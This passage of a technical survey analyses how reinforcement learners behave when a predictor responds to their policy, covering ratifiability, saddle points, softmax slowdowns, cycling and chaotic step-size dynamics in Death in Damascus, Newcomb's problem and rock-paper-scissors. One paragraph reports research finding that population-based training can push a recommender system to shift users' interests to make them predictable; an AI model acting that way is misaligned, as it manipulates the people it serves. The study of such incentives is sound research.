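|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Death in Damascus | Flee with probability 0.5 | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Fee of 2 for fleeing | Flee with probability 0.45 | No | No |
| Quadratic penalty | Play a₁ with probability 0.505 | No | No |
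| Shelter outside the cities | Toss a coin between the cities | No | Not ruled out |
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | No | Not ruled out |

In the second and third problems, the optimal policy mixes actions of unequal value, so a learner can't stay at that policy, however little it explores. Neither theorem guarantees that a learner converges at all.

The theorems do not cover policy-gradient methods, which Bell and colleagues left for later work. REINFORCE, for instance, adjusts its logits directly and does not need to keep value estimates or act greedily on them. The result could not extend to every policy-gradient method, because a learner that follows the full gradient settles at 0.45 in the costly-flight problem.

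When there is only one state, a learner that adjusts its action probabilities directly by the frozen-predictor gradient can rest only at a ratifiable policy. With the prediction fixed, average reward is linear in those probabilities, so if no small change raises it, no large change does either.

### Stable policies and their distance from the best

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, considers the same question for environments with many states. He proves that the frozen-environment gradient offers no improvement exactly when a policy is *locally* stable. Local stability weights the possible improvement in each state by how often the current policy visits it, while full performative stability weights it by how often the alternative policy would visit that state. With one state the weights are the same, and both conditions reduce to ratifiability.

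Mandal also studies lotteries that draw a policy at the start of each episode, with the environment responding to the policy drawn. He shows that a simple learning rule can make such a lottery locally stable on average, even if the environment responds discontinuously. This matters when Death always goes to the more probable city, because no single policy is then ratifiable. Suppose the traveller draws p = 0.5 or p = 0.501 with equal chance. Death goes to Damascus in the first case and to Aleppo in the second, and the traveller averages 4.995. If those two responses stay fixed, any other policy would average 5, so switching would gain him only 0.005.

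Convergence results for gradient learners in performative reinforcement learning mostly concern stable policies. Mandal and colleagues represent a policy by a vector d, which records the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Their gradient learner observes the current rewards r, adds η(r − λd) to d, and then moves to the nearest vector that the current transition probabilities allow. The term λd comes from a quadratic penalty that stabilizes learning. Because the rule treats r as a constant, it leaves out the prediction effect. Mandal and colleagues prove that the learner converges to a policy that is stable for the penalized objective if λ is large enough, the step size η is 1/λ, and the environment responds weakly enough to the policy.

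They also bound such a policy's shortfall from the best one. Let ε measure how strongly the rewards and transitions respond to the policy. For a suitable λ and small ε, repeatedly finding the best policy for the current environment under the same penalty leads to a return within a term of order ε^(2/3) of the optimum. A stable policy is therefore nearly optimal when the environment hardly reacts.

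The bound is loose, however. It includes the factor (1 − γ)^(−14/3), where the discount factor γ is the weight given to the next step's reward relative to the present one. At γ = 0.9 this expression is about 46,000, although returns can't exceed 10 if no reward exceeds 1. Mandal and colleagues expect a more careful analysis to improve the bound, but no analysis could remove its dependence on ε, because the gap in the quadratic-penalty problem grows without limit as the predictor's response strengthens.

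In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) study games in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. They show that players who independently follow their own ordinary policy gradients come close to a performatively stable equilibrium at some point in training. The remaining error depends partly on how strongly the environment responds. A lone learner is the one-player case, so this result answers part of the question Bell and colleagues left open, and it again suggests that gradient learners approach stable policies.

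### Adding the missing terms

Mandal and colleagues had left open whether policy-gradient methods could find stable policies. Basu and colleagues took up a variant of the question and designed a policy-gradient algorithm, PePG, that aims for the optimal policy instead. With one state, their gradient is the average over sampled actions of

(q(a; π) − J(π)) ∇log π(a) + ∇q(a; π),

where ∇ denotes the derivative with respect to the logits. The first part is what REINFORCE estimates, with the average return subtracted, and the second is the prediction effect. For the traveller at p = 0.45, they contribute −0.2475 and +0.2475 to the slope for Aleppo's logit, so he stays put. With many states, the term for the transitions multiplies the advantage of the chosen action, which is its value minus the state's average, by the derivative of the log-probability of the next state.

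The learner can observe rewards and next states, but it needs a model of how the environment responds to its policy to calculate the derivatives ∇q and ∇log P, where P is the transition probability, because they depend on what would happen under slightly different policies. In part of their analysis, Basu and colleagues assume a model in which rewards are linear in the policy's parameters and transition probabilities come from an exponential family. A traveller has a model of the environment's response if he knows that Death samples from his policy, but not if he knows only his past rewards under a single policy.

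Their convergence theorem assumes a softmax policy, bounded rewards, and rewards and transitions that change smoothly with the policy. It also requires the learner to visit often enough the states and actions that the optimal policy uses. A number Cov measures this as the largest ratio between the optimal policy's visits and the learner's. To get within ε + O(Cov/(1 − γ)²) of the best return, the learner needs a number of steps proportional to

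|S| |A|² Cov² / (ε²(1 − γ)³),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ε is now the chosen tolerance. The guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which need not be the last.

More training reduces ε but not the other error term. For the special family of environments, that term shrinks to order 1/(1 − γ), but when rewards are bounded, returns vary over a range of the same order. The theorem therefore permits a result far below the optimum, although the paper's abstract describes PePG as converging to performatively optimal policies. Basu and colleagues note that this second term vanishes if the environment's response to the policy fades over time. They also report that the corresponding errors for stability-seeking methods are larger, of order 1/(1 − γ)⁴ or more.

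They tested PePG on an 8 × 8 gridworld adapted from Mandal and colleagues. The learner proposes moves for an actor that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and a second agent can override each move. The second agent responds to the learner's policy, so the learner's environment changes whenever its policy does. Basu and colleagues ran each algorithm for 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds and γ = 0.9:

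| Algorithm | Return after training | Change in behaviour between iterations |
|---|---|---|
| PePG | about 18 | about 10⁻² |
| PePG with entropy regularization | about 11 | about 10⁻² |
| Repeated optimization from samples (Mandal and colleagues) | near 0 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Delayed retraining on data from several deployments | little improvement | mostly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² |

The repeated optimizer settled almost completely, at a low return. PePG earned far more but was still changing its policy when training ended.

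The ranking fits the theory, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Every reward that Basu and colleagues list for the gridworld is a penalty, from −0.01 for an ordinary cell to −0.5 for a hazard, so these rewards can't add up to the plotted return of 18. The plotted returns must use another scale or include something not listed. The comparison also lacks an ordinary policy gradient, so it doesn't isolate the effect of PePG's additional terms. Running PePG with and without those terms would be a cleaner test.

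Chen and Huang also aim for the performatively optimal policy, but they estimate the gradient of an entropy-regularized objective by perturbing the policy.

### Comparing whole policies

A learner can also avoid the frozen-predictor gradient by not using a gradient. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to policies instead of actions. These learners generally converge to the policy with the highest expected return among those they consider, because the returns observed under each policy include the effect of the predictor's response to it.

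Selection among learners can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting earns a higher reward in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward in the next one. They trained the agent to maximize only the current reward, so they wanted it to defect. Ordinary learners mostly defected, although Q-learning sometimes cooperated.

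Adding population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, made cooperation much more common. A learner that cooperates with its future self gets more total reward between replacements, so it is more likely to be copied, even though its own updates don't account for the benefit of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues counted this as a failure, because a recommender system trained in the same way might learn to change its users' interests to make them easier to predict. They tried to fix it by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier behaviour. The rotation worked in the simple tests but not in their simulation of content recommendation.

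Aryal and colleagues use an infra-Bayesian agent that compares policies by direct calculation. It rates each policy in a finite list, which includes mixed policies, by its worst case, then samples an action from the highest-rated one. In the problems with a predictor, they gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. One-boxing is optimal when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.55, and in simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at that point. They report that the agent also behaved optimally in Death in Damascus, in the asymmetric variant, and in the coordination game.

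Of these four problems, only Newcomb's has an unratifiable optimum, and that optimum is a pure policy. The tests therefore include no unratifiable mixture, such as fleeing with probability 0.45 when fleeing reduces the payoff by 2. The agent should find this mixture if it is among the candidate policies. If the candidate probabilities are spaced 0.1 apart, the best available are 0.4 and 0.5, which both return 4.00.

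Aryal and colleagues' other tests were bandit problems, in which the agent chooses repeatedly between arms with unknown payoffs and nobody predicts its policy. In one, the better arm carried a small risk of losing 1,000 in some worlds. When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered this loss in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for a greedy Bayesian agent that wrongly expected safe worlds. A Bayesian agent with the right expectations did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

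Listing policies becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. With probabilities in steps of 0.05, there are 21 policies for two actions, 231 for three and about 10 million for ten. A gradient learner avoids the list by using only the slope at its current policy.

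## Where can gradient ascent stall below the best policy?

A learner that follows the full gradient can stop at any stationary point, including a minimum, a saddle point or a local maximum that is worse than the best policy. It can also spend a very long time near a policy that always plays the same action. The full gradient includes the predictor's response, so none of these failures comes from overlooking the predictor.

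### Rock-paper-scissors against a sampling predictor

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that draws its action from the agent's own policy. The agent receives w for a win, 0 for a draw and −l for a loss, where w and l are positive. If r, p and s are its probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, then

q(rock) = ws − lp, q(paper) = wr − ls and q(scissors) = wp − lr.

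Two players with the same policy are equally likely to win, and each wins with probability rp + ps + sr. The expected return is therefore

J = (w − l)(rp + ps + sr).

Mixing uniformly is the only ratifiable policy, whatever the values of w and l. An agent that always plays rock would rather play paper. If it mixes only rock and paper, paper has a positive value and rock a negative one, and the other pairs work the same way. A ratifiable policy must therefore play all three actions, and their values must be equal. Setting q(rock) equal to q(paper) gives (w + l)s = wr + lp, so s is a weighted average of r and p. By the same argument, r and p are each weighted averages of the other two probabilities, so all three must be equal.

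The sum rp + ps + sr is largest, at 1/3, when the agent mixes uniformly, and zero when it always plays the same action. Uniform mixing, the only ratifiable policy, is therefore the best policy if a win adds more utility than a loss removes, and the worst if a loss removes more than a win adds.

If w = l, every policy returns 0. The prediction effect of each action exactly cancels its action value, so the full gradient is zero everywhere. An agent that plays rock with probability 0.9 and paper and scissors with probability 0.05 each would rather play paper, which is worth 0.85 if w = 1. A full-gradient learner would still keep this policy, but it loses nothing by doing so because no other policy earns more.

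### A minimum, three saddle points and three peaks

Bell and colleagues' loss-averse version of the game sets w = 1 and l = 10, so J = −9(rp + ps + sr). Bell and colleagues used it to study value-based learners, which appear to cycle in it. The return can also be written as

J = −3 + 4.5d²,

where d is the distance between the policy and uniform mixing, so that d² = (r − 1/3)² + (p − 1/3)² + (s − 1/3)². The possible policies form a triangle, and the return is a bowl over it, lowest at the centre and highest at the three corners.

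The first-order test for a stationary point requires the full gradient's entries to be equal for all played actions and no higher for unplayed ones. Here the entry for action a is −9(1 − π(a)), so the played actions must have equal probabilities. Seven policies pass: uniform mixing, the three even mixtures of two actions, and the three pure policies. The table gives one example of each type, listing rock, paper and scissors in that order.

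| Policy | Return | Action values | Full gradient | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −3 | −3, −3, −3 | −6, −6, −6 | Minimum |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | −2.25 | −5, 0.5, −4.5 | −4.5, −4.5, −9 | Saddle point |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0, 1, −10 | 0, −9, −9 | Maximum |

A second-order test separates these types by curvature. In the version in *Multiplicative Weights Update as a Distributed Constrained Optimization Algorithm* (Panageas, Piliouras and Wang, 2018), a stationary policy passes if the return doesn't curve upwards when probability shifts among the actions it plays. The curvature along a shift v, whose entries sum to zero, is vᵀ(U + Uᵀ)v. In this game, that equals 9 times the squared length of v, so it is positive for every nonzero shift.

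- Uniform mixing fails the test. Every shift raises the return, so the policy is a minimum. Moving 0.1 from rock to paper, for example, raises the return to −2.91.
- An even mixture of rock and paper also fails. Moving 0.1 from rock to paper raises the return from −2.25 to −2.16. However, moving a small probability from both to scissors lowers it, at an initial rate of 4.5, so the policy is a saddle point.
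- Always playing rock passes, because there is no second played action to shift probability to. Every permitted change lowers the return at an initial rate of 9, so the policy is a maximum.

The best policies are unratifiable. An agent that always plays rock draws every round, and it would prefer to play paper and win 1. But a policy that randomizes between moves wins and loses equally often, and each loss subtracts ten times as much as a win adds, so it does worse on average than always drawing.

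### Starting on a tie

The usual starting point for a softmax learner, with all logits at zero, is exactly the minimum of this game. The slope of J with respect to an action's logit is

9π(a)(π(a) − Σ_b π(b)²),

which is zero for all three actions when each has probability 1/3. A learner with exact gradients would stay there forever, earning −3.

Gradient ascent can also stall when two actions start with equal probability. Suppose the learner starts with probabilities of 0.4 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.2 for scissors. The slopes for the three logits are 0.144, 0.144 and −0.288. Rock and paper receive identical updates at every step, so their probabilities stay equal while that of scissors falls towards zero. The learner approaches the saddle point, and its return rises from −2.88 towards a limit of −2.25. If it starts from (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) instead, the probabilities of rock and paper fall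 towards zero and the learner approaches the optimal policy of always playing scissors.

Only an exact tie leads to the saddle. The gap between the logits of rock and paper changes at a rate of

9(r − p)(r + p − Σ_b π(b)²).

Near the even mixture of rock and paper, the last factor is about 1/2, so any gap between their probabilities grows. Gradient ascent therefore reaches a saddle point only from starting policies on three line segments inside the triangle, and a starting policy chosen at random from the triangle has probability zero of being on one.

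A learner that measures the full gradient by deploying slightly different policies will also usually move off the minimum on its first update, because it can test each policy for only finitely many rounds and its estimates will contain errors. The gradient then amplifies the deviation. Small deviations from uniform mixing grow roughly as eᵗ, where t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. A deviation of 0.001 reaches 0.1 at about t = 4.6, or after 46 steps of size 0.1. At a saddle point, a deviation in favour of rock or paper grows as e^(2.25t), so the same increase takes about 20 steps.

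### When do learners avoid saddle points?

General theorems guarantee this kind of escape for *strict* saddle points. When a learner maximizes return, these are stationary points where the return curves upwards in at least one direction, so the definition includes minima. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, proved that gradient methods with random starting points have probability zero of converging to a strict saddle point. Their result applies to ordinary gradient ascent if the objective is twice differentiable and its gradient doesn't change too quickly relative to the step size.

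Near a strict saddle, each step shrinks the learner's displacement from the saddle in some directions and increases it in others. The learner can converge to the saddle only if it starts with no displacement in the growing directions, apart from small corrections for the curvature of the landscape. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with gradient descent on ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y². Every start with y = 0 leads to the saddle at the origin, while other starts that converge lead to the minimum at y = 1 or y = −1. The line y = 0 corresponds to a tie between rock and paper.

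The saddle must be strict for the theorem to hold. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) extends the theorem to learners that adjust their step size as they go, but also gives a counterexample for saddles that aren't strict. Gradient descent on x³, starting from a small positive x and taking small steps, converges to x = 0 even though the function is lower for every negative x. Rock-paper-scissors with w = l has no curvature anywhere, so these theorems don't apply to it.

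In the loss-averse game, Lee and colleagues' theorem covers uniform mixing if the learner draws its initial logits at random, but not if it sets them all to zero. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the three saddle points. They lie on the edges of the triangle, where one action has probability zero, and a softmax learner can give an action probability zero only if that action's logit is minus infinity.

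Panageas and colleagues address saddle points on the boundary with a different algorithm, multiplicative weights. At each step, it multiplies each action's probability by 1 plus ε times its entry in the full gradient, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. They proved that, with small enough steps, almost no starting point leads to a policy that fails the first- or second-order test. If the return is a polynomial with isolated stationary points, as here, a random start leads with probability one to a policy that passes both tests. In the loss-averse game, that policy is one of the three optimal ones.

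A learner with a fixed starting point must rely on noise to avoid strict saddles. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient methods avoid them with probability one if the noise's average size in every direction never falls below some positive constant. However, noise from sampling actions can fade as a policy becomes nearly pure.

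Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed this condition in *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness*. Their proof allows the noise to vanish near a stationary point or to be absent in some directions. They show that for almost every sequence of random samples, the starting points that lead to a strict saddle have measure zero. This result requires a random starting point, so a learner that starts with all logits at zero still needs noise to push it away from the saddle.

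### An inferior peak

Even with noise or a random start, gradient ascent can still stall at a local maximum below the best policy. In Bell and colleagues' coordination game, where the agent tries to match a partner who samples from the same policy, the return is lowest when the probability p of playing a is 1/3. Starting above 1/3, gradient ascent leads to always playing a, which earns 2, but starting below 1/3, it leads to always playing b, which earns only 1. Close to p = 0, raising p lowers the return at a rate of about 2, because when the agent does play a, its partner usually plays b.

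All three stationary policies are ratifiable, so checking ratifiability doesn't distinguish the worse peak from the better one. If its logits start at zero, the learner starts at p = 1/2 and reaches the better peak. If its starting p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it has a one-in-three chance of reaching the worse peak. Restarting several times and keeping the best result is an effective remedy, because the chance that ten independent starts all lead to the worse peak is about 1 in 59,000.

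If both forms of coordination give the same return, the minimum moves to the usual starting point. Emmons and colleagues give an example with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, each too large for one taxi. The taxis earn 1 if they serve the same group and 0 if they split up. Tossing fair coins is a Nash equilibrium, but its expected return is only 1/2, the lowest of any shared policy.

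Emmons and colleagues also measured how often local search misses the best shared policy. They generated symmetric games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each combination of player and action counts. On each game they ran two algorithms ten times each from random starts: a standard method for constrained optimization and the replicator dynamic, a model of how strategies spread through a population. They treated the best of the 20 results as the optimum, since the true optimum is computationally hard to find. Single runs found it up to 93% of the time in small games with random payoffs, but as little as 24% in larger ones and in coordination games. The best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time.

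### Slow progress near pure policies

A softmax learner can also stall where the return is steep. Consider a choice between two actions, and let a single logit θ control the probability p of one of them, with the other logit fixed at zero. Then dp/dθ = p(1 − p), so the slope of the return with respect to θ is p(1 − p)J′(p). Gradient ascent changes θ at this rate, and converting the change in θ back into a change in p brings in the same factor again:

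dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²J′(p).

When p is small, this is about p²J′(0), so the time needed to leave the corner is proportional to 1/p. In Death in Damascus with a fee of 2 for fleeing, J′(0) = 18. Raising the probability of fleeing to 0.1 takes about 5.6 units of time from p = 0.01, 56 from p = 0.001 and 557 from p = 0.0001. A learner that adjusted p directly would start at a speed of about 18 in each case. A softmax learner that starts close enough to the corner can look as if it has converged, even though the corner is not a stationary point.

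The same factor slows the approach to a pure optimum. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, if the learner almost always plays rock and plays paper and scissors equally rarely, its return after a long time t is about −0.67/t.

Similar delays occur without any predictor. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyzes exact-gradient learners whose actions have fixed average rewards. It proves that the shortfall from the best return shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and that no faster rate is possible with bounded step sizes. But the constant in this rate depends heavily on the starting policy. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a learner that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was close to the optimum after 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, the learner took more than 7,000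 steps to leave a suboptimal corner.

At the start of the slow case, the average reward is 0.149, so the best action's logit rises at 0.01 × (1 − 0.149) = 0.0085 and the second-best action's at 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.149) = 0.0376. The second-best action therefore pulls ahead, even though the best action has the larger advantage over the average.

*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, by Mei, Xiao and colleagues, confirms that the 1/p delay can occur with fixed rewards. It proves that, for some starts, the escape time is at least a constant divided by the product of the best action's initial probability and its reward advantage over the runner-up. In problems with many states, the delays can compound. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, by Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), constructs cases where the number of steps gradient ascent needs is the number of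 states raised to a power that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), even with exact gradients and a favourable start.

In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) propose giving less weight to actions that are both rare and worse than average. Such actions lower the average reward, which makes the dominant action look better than it is and so makes the policy favor it even more. In simulations with three actions, their method escaped from the dominant action much faster than the ordinary gradient as the gap between the two best rewards narrowed.

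They describe their bound on the escape time as logarithmic in the ratio of the dominant action's initial probability to the best action's initial probability, p. But the bound also contains a factor of 1/ε₀, where ε₀ is the total initial probability of all actions except the dominant one. The theorem requires p to be at least a fixed share of ε₀, so the bound still grows at least as fast as 1/p. With only two actions, there is no third action to slow the learner, and the method offers no speed-up near the corner.

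Their method can also create a new stalling point when states share parameters. In an example with two states, one action earns 10 in the first state and −100 in the second, and the learner must choose it with the same probability in both. The ordinary gradient correctly reduces this probability to zero. The limiting form of their method, which ignores every worse-than-average action, settles at a probability of 1/11.

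When rewards are fixed, sampling noise doesn't prevent REINFORCE from eventually finding the best action. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that it converges to that action with probability one at any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. As an action's probability approaches one, the updates from sampling it shrink, so the learner keeps trying at least one other action. The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes, and it doesn't apply to problems with a predictor, where an action's average reward changes with the policy.

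## When do learners cycle or fail to settle?

A learner that follows the full gradient in small enough steps never cycles, because its return keeps rising until the learner stops. Cycles can arise if the learner treats the prediction as fixed, takes steps that are too large, or faces a predictor that responds late or in jumps.

### Why continuous ascent cannot cycle

Suppose a learner's parameters x move continuously along the gradient of a smooth return J, so that dx/dt = ∇J(x). Then

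dJ/dt = ∇J(x) · dx/dt = |∇J(x)|² ≥ 0, with equality only at stationary points.

A learner cannot come back to an earlier policy, because its return rises as it learns and the same policy always has the same return.

This argument applies whether the learner adjusts its probabilities directly or through softmax logits. It doesn't apply to the frozen-predictor gradient in general, because that isn't always the gradient of a function. A learner that follows the frozen-predictor gradient continuously still can't cycle if there are only two actions. Its policy then moves along a line, and the direction of motion at each point is fixed, so it can't return to a point it has left. It also can't cycle if the sampling predictor's payoff table is symmetric, because the frozen-predictor gradient is then half the full gradient, which the argument covers. Rock-paper-scissors has three actions and an asymmetric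 table, so neither result rules out cycling there.

### Circling in rock-paper-scissors

The cycle is easiest to see for a *natural-gradient* learner, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy and not by how much it changes the logits. With the predictor frozen, each logit rises at a rate equal to its action's advantage, q(a; π) − J(π). The probabilities then follow

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · (q(a; π) − J(π)).

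This is the *replicator equation* from evolutionary game theory, in which an action's share of the population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average.

As before, let a win add w and a loss subtract l. If the agent plays a little too much rock, paper becomes the most valuable action and its share grows, which makes scissors more valuable, and so on. A small deviation from uniform mixing therefore rotates at (w + l)/(2√3) radians per unit of time. It also grows at a rate of (l − w)/6.

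| Game | Growth rate | Frozen-predictor learner | Full-gradient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 10, l = 1 | −1.5 | Spirals in to uniform mixing | Climbs to uniform mixing |
| w = l = 1 | 0 | Circles forever | Stays where it starts |
| w = 1, l = 10 | 1.5 | Spirals out towards the edges | Climbs to a pure policy, unless it starts on a tie |

These rates describe only small deviations. For larger ones, we can track the product of the three probabilities, whose logarithm changes at a rate of 1.5(w − l)d², where d is the distance from uniform mixing. If w = l, the product stays constant, so the learner moves along a closed loop. If l exceeds w, the product shrinks towards zero, so the learner approaches the edges of the triangle of policies.

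In the loss-averse game (w = 1, l = 10), a deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in about 3.1 units of time, or roughly one and a half turns. The learner then cycles from nearly pure rock to paper, to scissors and back to rock. Near pure rock, paper's share grows at rate 1 while scissors' share shrinks at rate 10. By the time paper takes over, scissors is so rare that it takes about ten times as long to recover, so each stay near a corner lasts about ten times as long as the previous one.

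This learner never settles, but its average return approaches zero, the best possible in this game. It spends almost all its time near pure policies, where its return is about 0. Its return drops to around −2.25 only during the brief crossings between them. An ordinary softmax learner with a frozen predictor also spirals away from uniform mixing, at a third of the speed.

### Steps that are too large

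Real learners move in steps, so they can overshoot a peak. In the symmetric Death in Damascus problem, suppose the learner has a single logit θ for Aleppo and the other logit is fixed at zero. Near the peak at θ = 0, the slope of the return with respect to θ is about −2.5θ, so a step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − 2.5η. The learner converges if this factor is between −1 and 1, which limits η to below 0.8. The frozen-predictor gradient is half as large, so its limit is 1.6. If both logits adjust, each step changes the gap between them twice as much, and the limits fall to 0.4 and 0.8.

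With η = 1, a full-gradient learner that starts at p = 0.2 moves to 0.63, 0.34, 0.69 and 0.31, and eventually alternates between about 0.30 and 0.70. It earns 4.23 per round instead of 5.

The natural-gradient learner also has a version with finite steps, called *Hedge*. It is a form of multiplicative weights in which the factor for each action is exp(η · q(a; π)). For the traveller, who flees with probability p, one step is

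p → p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(20η(p − b))),

where b is the ratifiable probability of fleeing, 1/2 − c/20 for a fee of c.

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula to describe a large population of drivers who choose between two roads, each of which gets slower as more drivers take it. Drivers leave the crowded road, and if they all react strongly, the other road becomes crowded. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018) derived the formula from two learners who face each other and always use identical policies. That setup is closer to a traveller facing a predictor that samples from his policy.

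For the symmetric case, Chotibut and colleagues proved that the learner converges to p = 1/2 from every mixed start if η is at most 0.4 (20η ≤ 8). Above that, almost every start leads to a cycle between two policies. At η = 0.5, the learner alternates between fleeing with probability 0.145 and fleeing with probability 0.855, and earns 2.48. As η grows, the two policies approach the pure ones and the return approaches zero.

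A fee makes the behaviour more complicated. With a fee of 2, b is 0.4, and the ratifiable policy repels the learner when η exceeds about 0.417. Chotibut and colleagues proved that for any b other than 1/2, large enough steps produce cycles of every length and *Li–Yorke chaos*. In Li–Yorke chaos, there is an uncountable set of starting policies for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. They proved this by finding a cycle of length three, which is known to imply both results.

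A typical run can still be predictable when the dynamics are chaotic in this sense. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) notes that if b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and the steps are large enough, almost every start leads to a single cycle of length n. A traveller with a fee of 2 has b = 2/5, so he ends up repeating five policies. For other values of b, the final behaviour can depend on the start. In one of the paper's examples, corresponding to a fee of about 2.26 and η = 1.3, some starts lead to a cycle of four policies and others to a cycle of six.

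All these cycles have the same average. Chotibut and colleagues proved that p averages exactly b over time from every mixed start, whether the learner converges, cycles or behaves chaotically. But the average policy says little about the average return, because Death responds to each policy in turn. With a fee of 2, a learner whose p averages 0.4 earns

4 − 20 · Var(p)

per round, where Var(p) is the variance of p over time. For very large steps, the traveller's five policies are nearly pure, with two flights and three stays. His average return is then close to −0.8, compared with 4.00 for always using p = 0.4.

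A learner that follows the full gradient can also fail to settle. With a fee of 2, replacing the action values in the Hedge rule with the full gradient changes 20η to 40η and b to 0.45, the optimal probability of fleeing. The learner therefore becomes unstable at a smaller step size, about 0.202. Above that size, its policies average 0.45 but don't settle there.

### Strong responses as large steps

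Step size matters only relative to how strongly the environment responds. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows this for learners that predict a numerical outcome from several features. The outcome moves against the predictions by an amount proportional to the learners' combined influence L. Each learner repeatedly updates its model with an exponential rule like Hedge, treating the current data as fixed.

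Under mild technical conditions, the models converge to the stable point if the learning rates are small enough. The proof first treats learning as continuous and finds a function that decreases along every path until the models stop moving, much as J increases under gradient ascent. It then shows that small steps follow the continuous path closely enough to converge too. But Piliouras and Yu also proved that, at any fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic if L is large enough, even with two features and a single learner.

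In their simulation, one learner's model follows the same formula as the traveller's policy, with 20η(1 + L) in place of 20η and b = 0.7. At a learning rate of 0.05, the stable point repels the learner once L exceeds about 8.5. At L = 14, the learner behaved chaotically, even with gradients estimated from random samples of the data. The stable point is also the optimal one in this model, so step size alone can keep a learner from reaching the best policy.

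### A predictor that lags

Death may also need time to notice a change of policy. Suppose he keeps an estimate m of the traveller's probability of fleeing and waits in Aleppo with probability m. Each round, he moves m a fraction κ of the way towards the traveller's current p. The traveller adjusts p directly by s times the frozen-predictor gradient, which is now 10(1 − 2m).

Suppose s = 0.01, κ = 0.1, and both p and m start at 0.2. The traveller raises p while m is below 0.5. When m reaches 0.5 in round 14, p is already 0.74. Then p falls to about 0.41 by round 37 and rises to about 0.54 by round 60, so each swing is about 0.39 times as large as the one before. The traveller profits from the first swing. In round 9, for instance, he usually goes to Aleppo while Death usually waits in Damascus, and he earns 5.43 on average, more than any fixed policy could earn once Death had adapted to it.

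Each round multiplies the square of the swings' size by 1 − κ(1 − 20s), which is 0.92 here. The swings therefore shrink whenever s is below 0.05, however slowly Death responds. Above 0.05 they grow until p reaches 0 or 1. If Death responded instantly, the traveller could use steps of up to 0.1 without making the swings grow.

### A predictor that jumps

Now let Death always go to the likelier city, as in the earlier example without a ratifiable policy. The traveller then survives only if he draws the less likely city, so his return is

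J(p) = 10 · min(p, 1 − p),

which has a sharp peak of 5 at p = 1/2. Its slope is 10 on one side and −10 on the other, and doesn't shrink near the peak.

A learner with a fixed step size therefore can't slow down as it approaches the peak. If each step is η times the slope, with η = 0.01, p changes by 0.1 each time. Starting from 0.23, it moves to 0.33 and then alternates between 0.43 and 0.53. These two values earn 4.3 and 4.7, an average of 4.5. The average shortfall from the peak is 50η, so shrinking the steps over time removes it.

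Except at p = 1/2, a small change in policy doesn't change Death's choice, so the prediction effect is zero and the learner's gradient is the same whether or not it accounts for the predictor.

### Learners that estimate action values

The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied can settle only at ratifiable policies, but they may not settle at all. An ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring can't settle in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, and the learner always gives one city a higher probability.

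Suppose ε = 0.01 and the learner currently favours Damascus. It then goes to Aleppo with probability 0.01, so Damascus is worth 0.1 and Aleppo 9.9. Its estimate for Damascus falls and its estimate for Aleppo rises until it switches, and then the same thing happens in reverse. Over a long run it can visit both cities equally often. But Death responds to the policy in each round, which is always 0.99 for one city and 0.01 for the other, so the learner earns

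20 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.198

per round. A traveller who tossed a fair coin each time would have the same record of visits and would earn 5.

Other learners can mix evenly. Value-based softmax learners, for example, converge in some problems if their temperature β, which sets how randomly they choose, falls slowly towards zero. Bell and colleagues constructed the *Repellor Problem* to show that this isn't always possible. It has three actions in a ring, and the average reward for action aᵢ is

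π(aᵢ₊₁) + 8,788 · π(aᵢ) · B,

where a₃ is followed by a₁. The factor B is the product of the three differences π(aⱼ) − 1/4 if every probability is at least 1/4, and zero otherwise. Uniform mixing is the only ratifiable policy.

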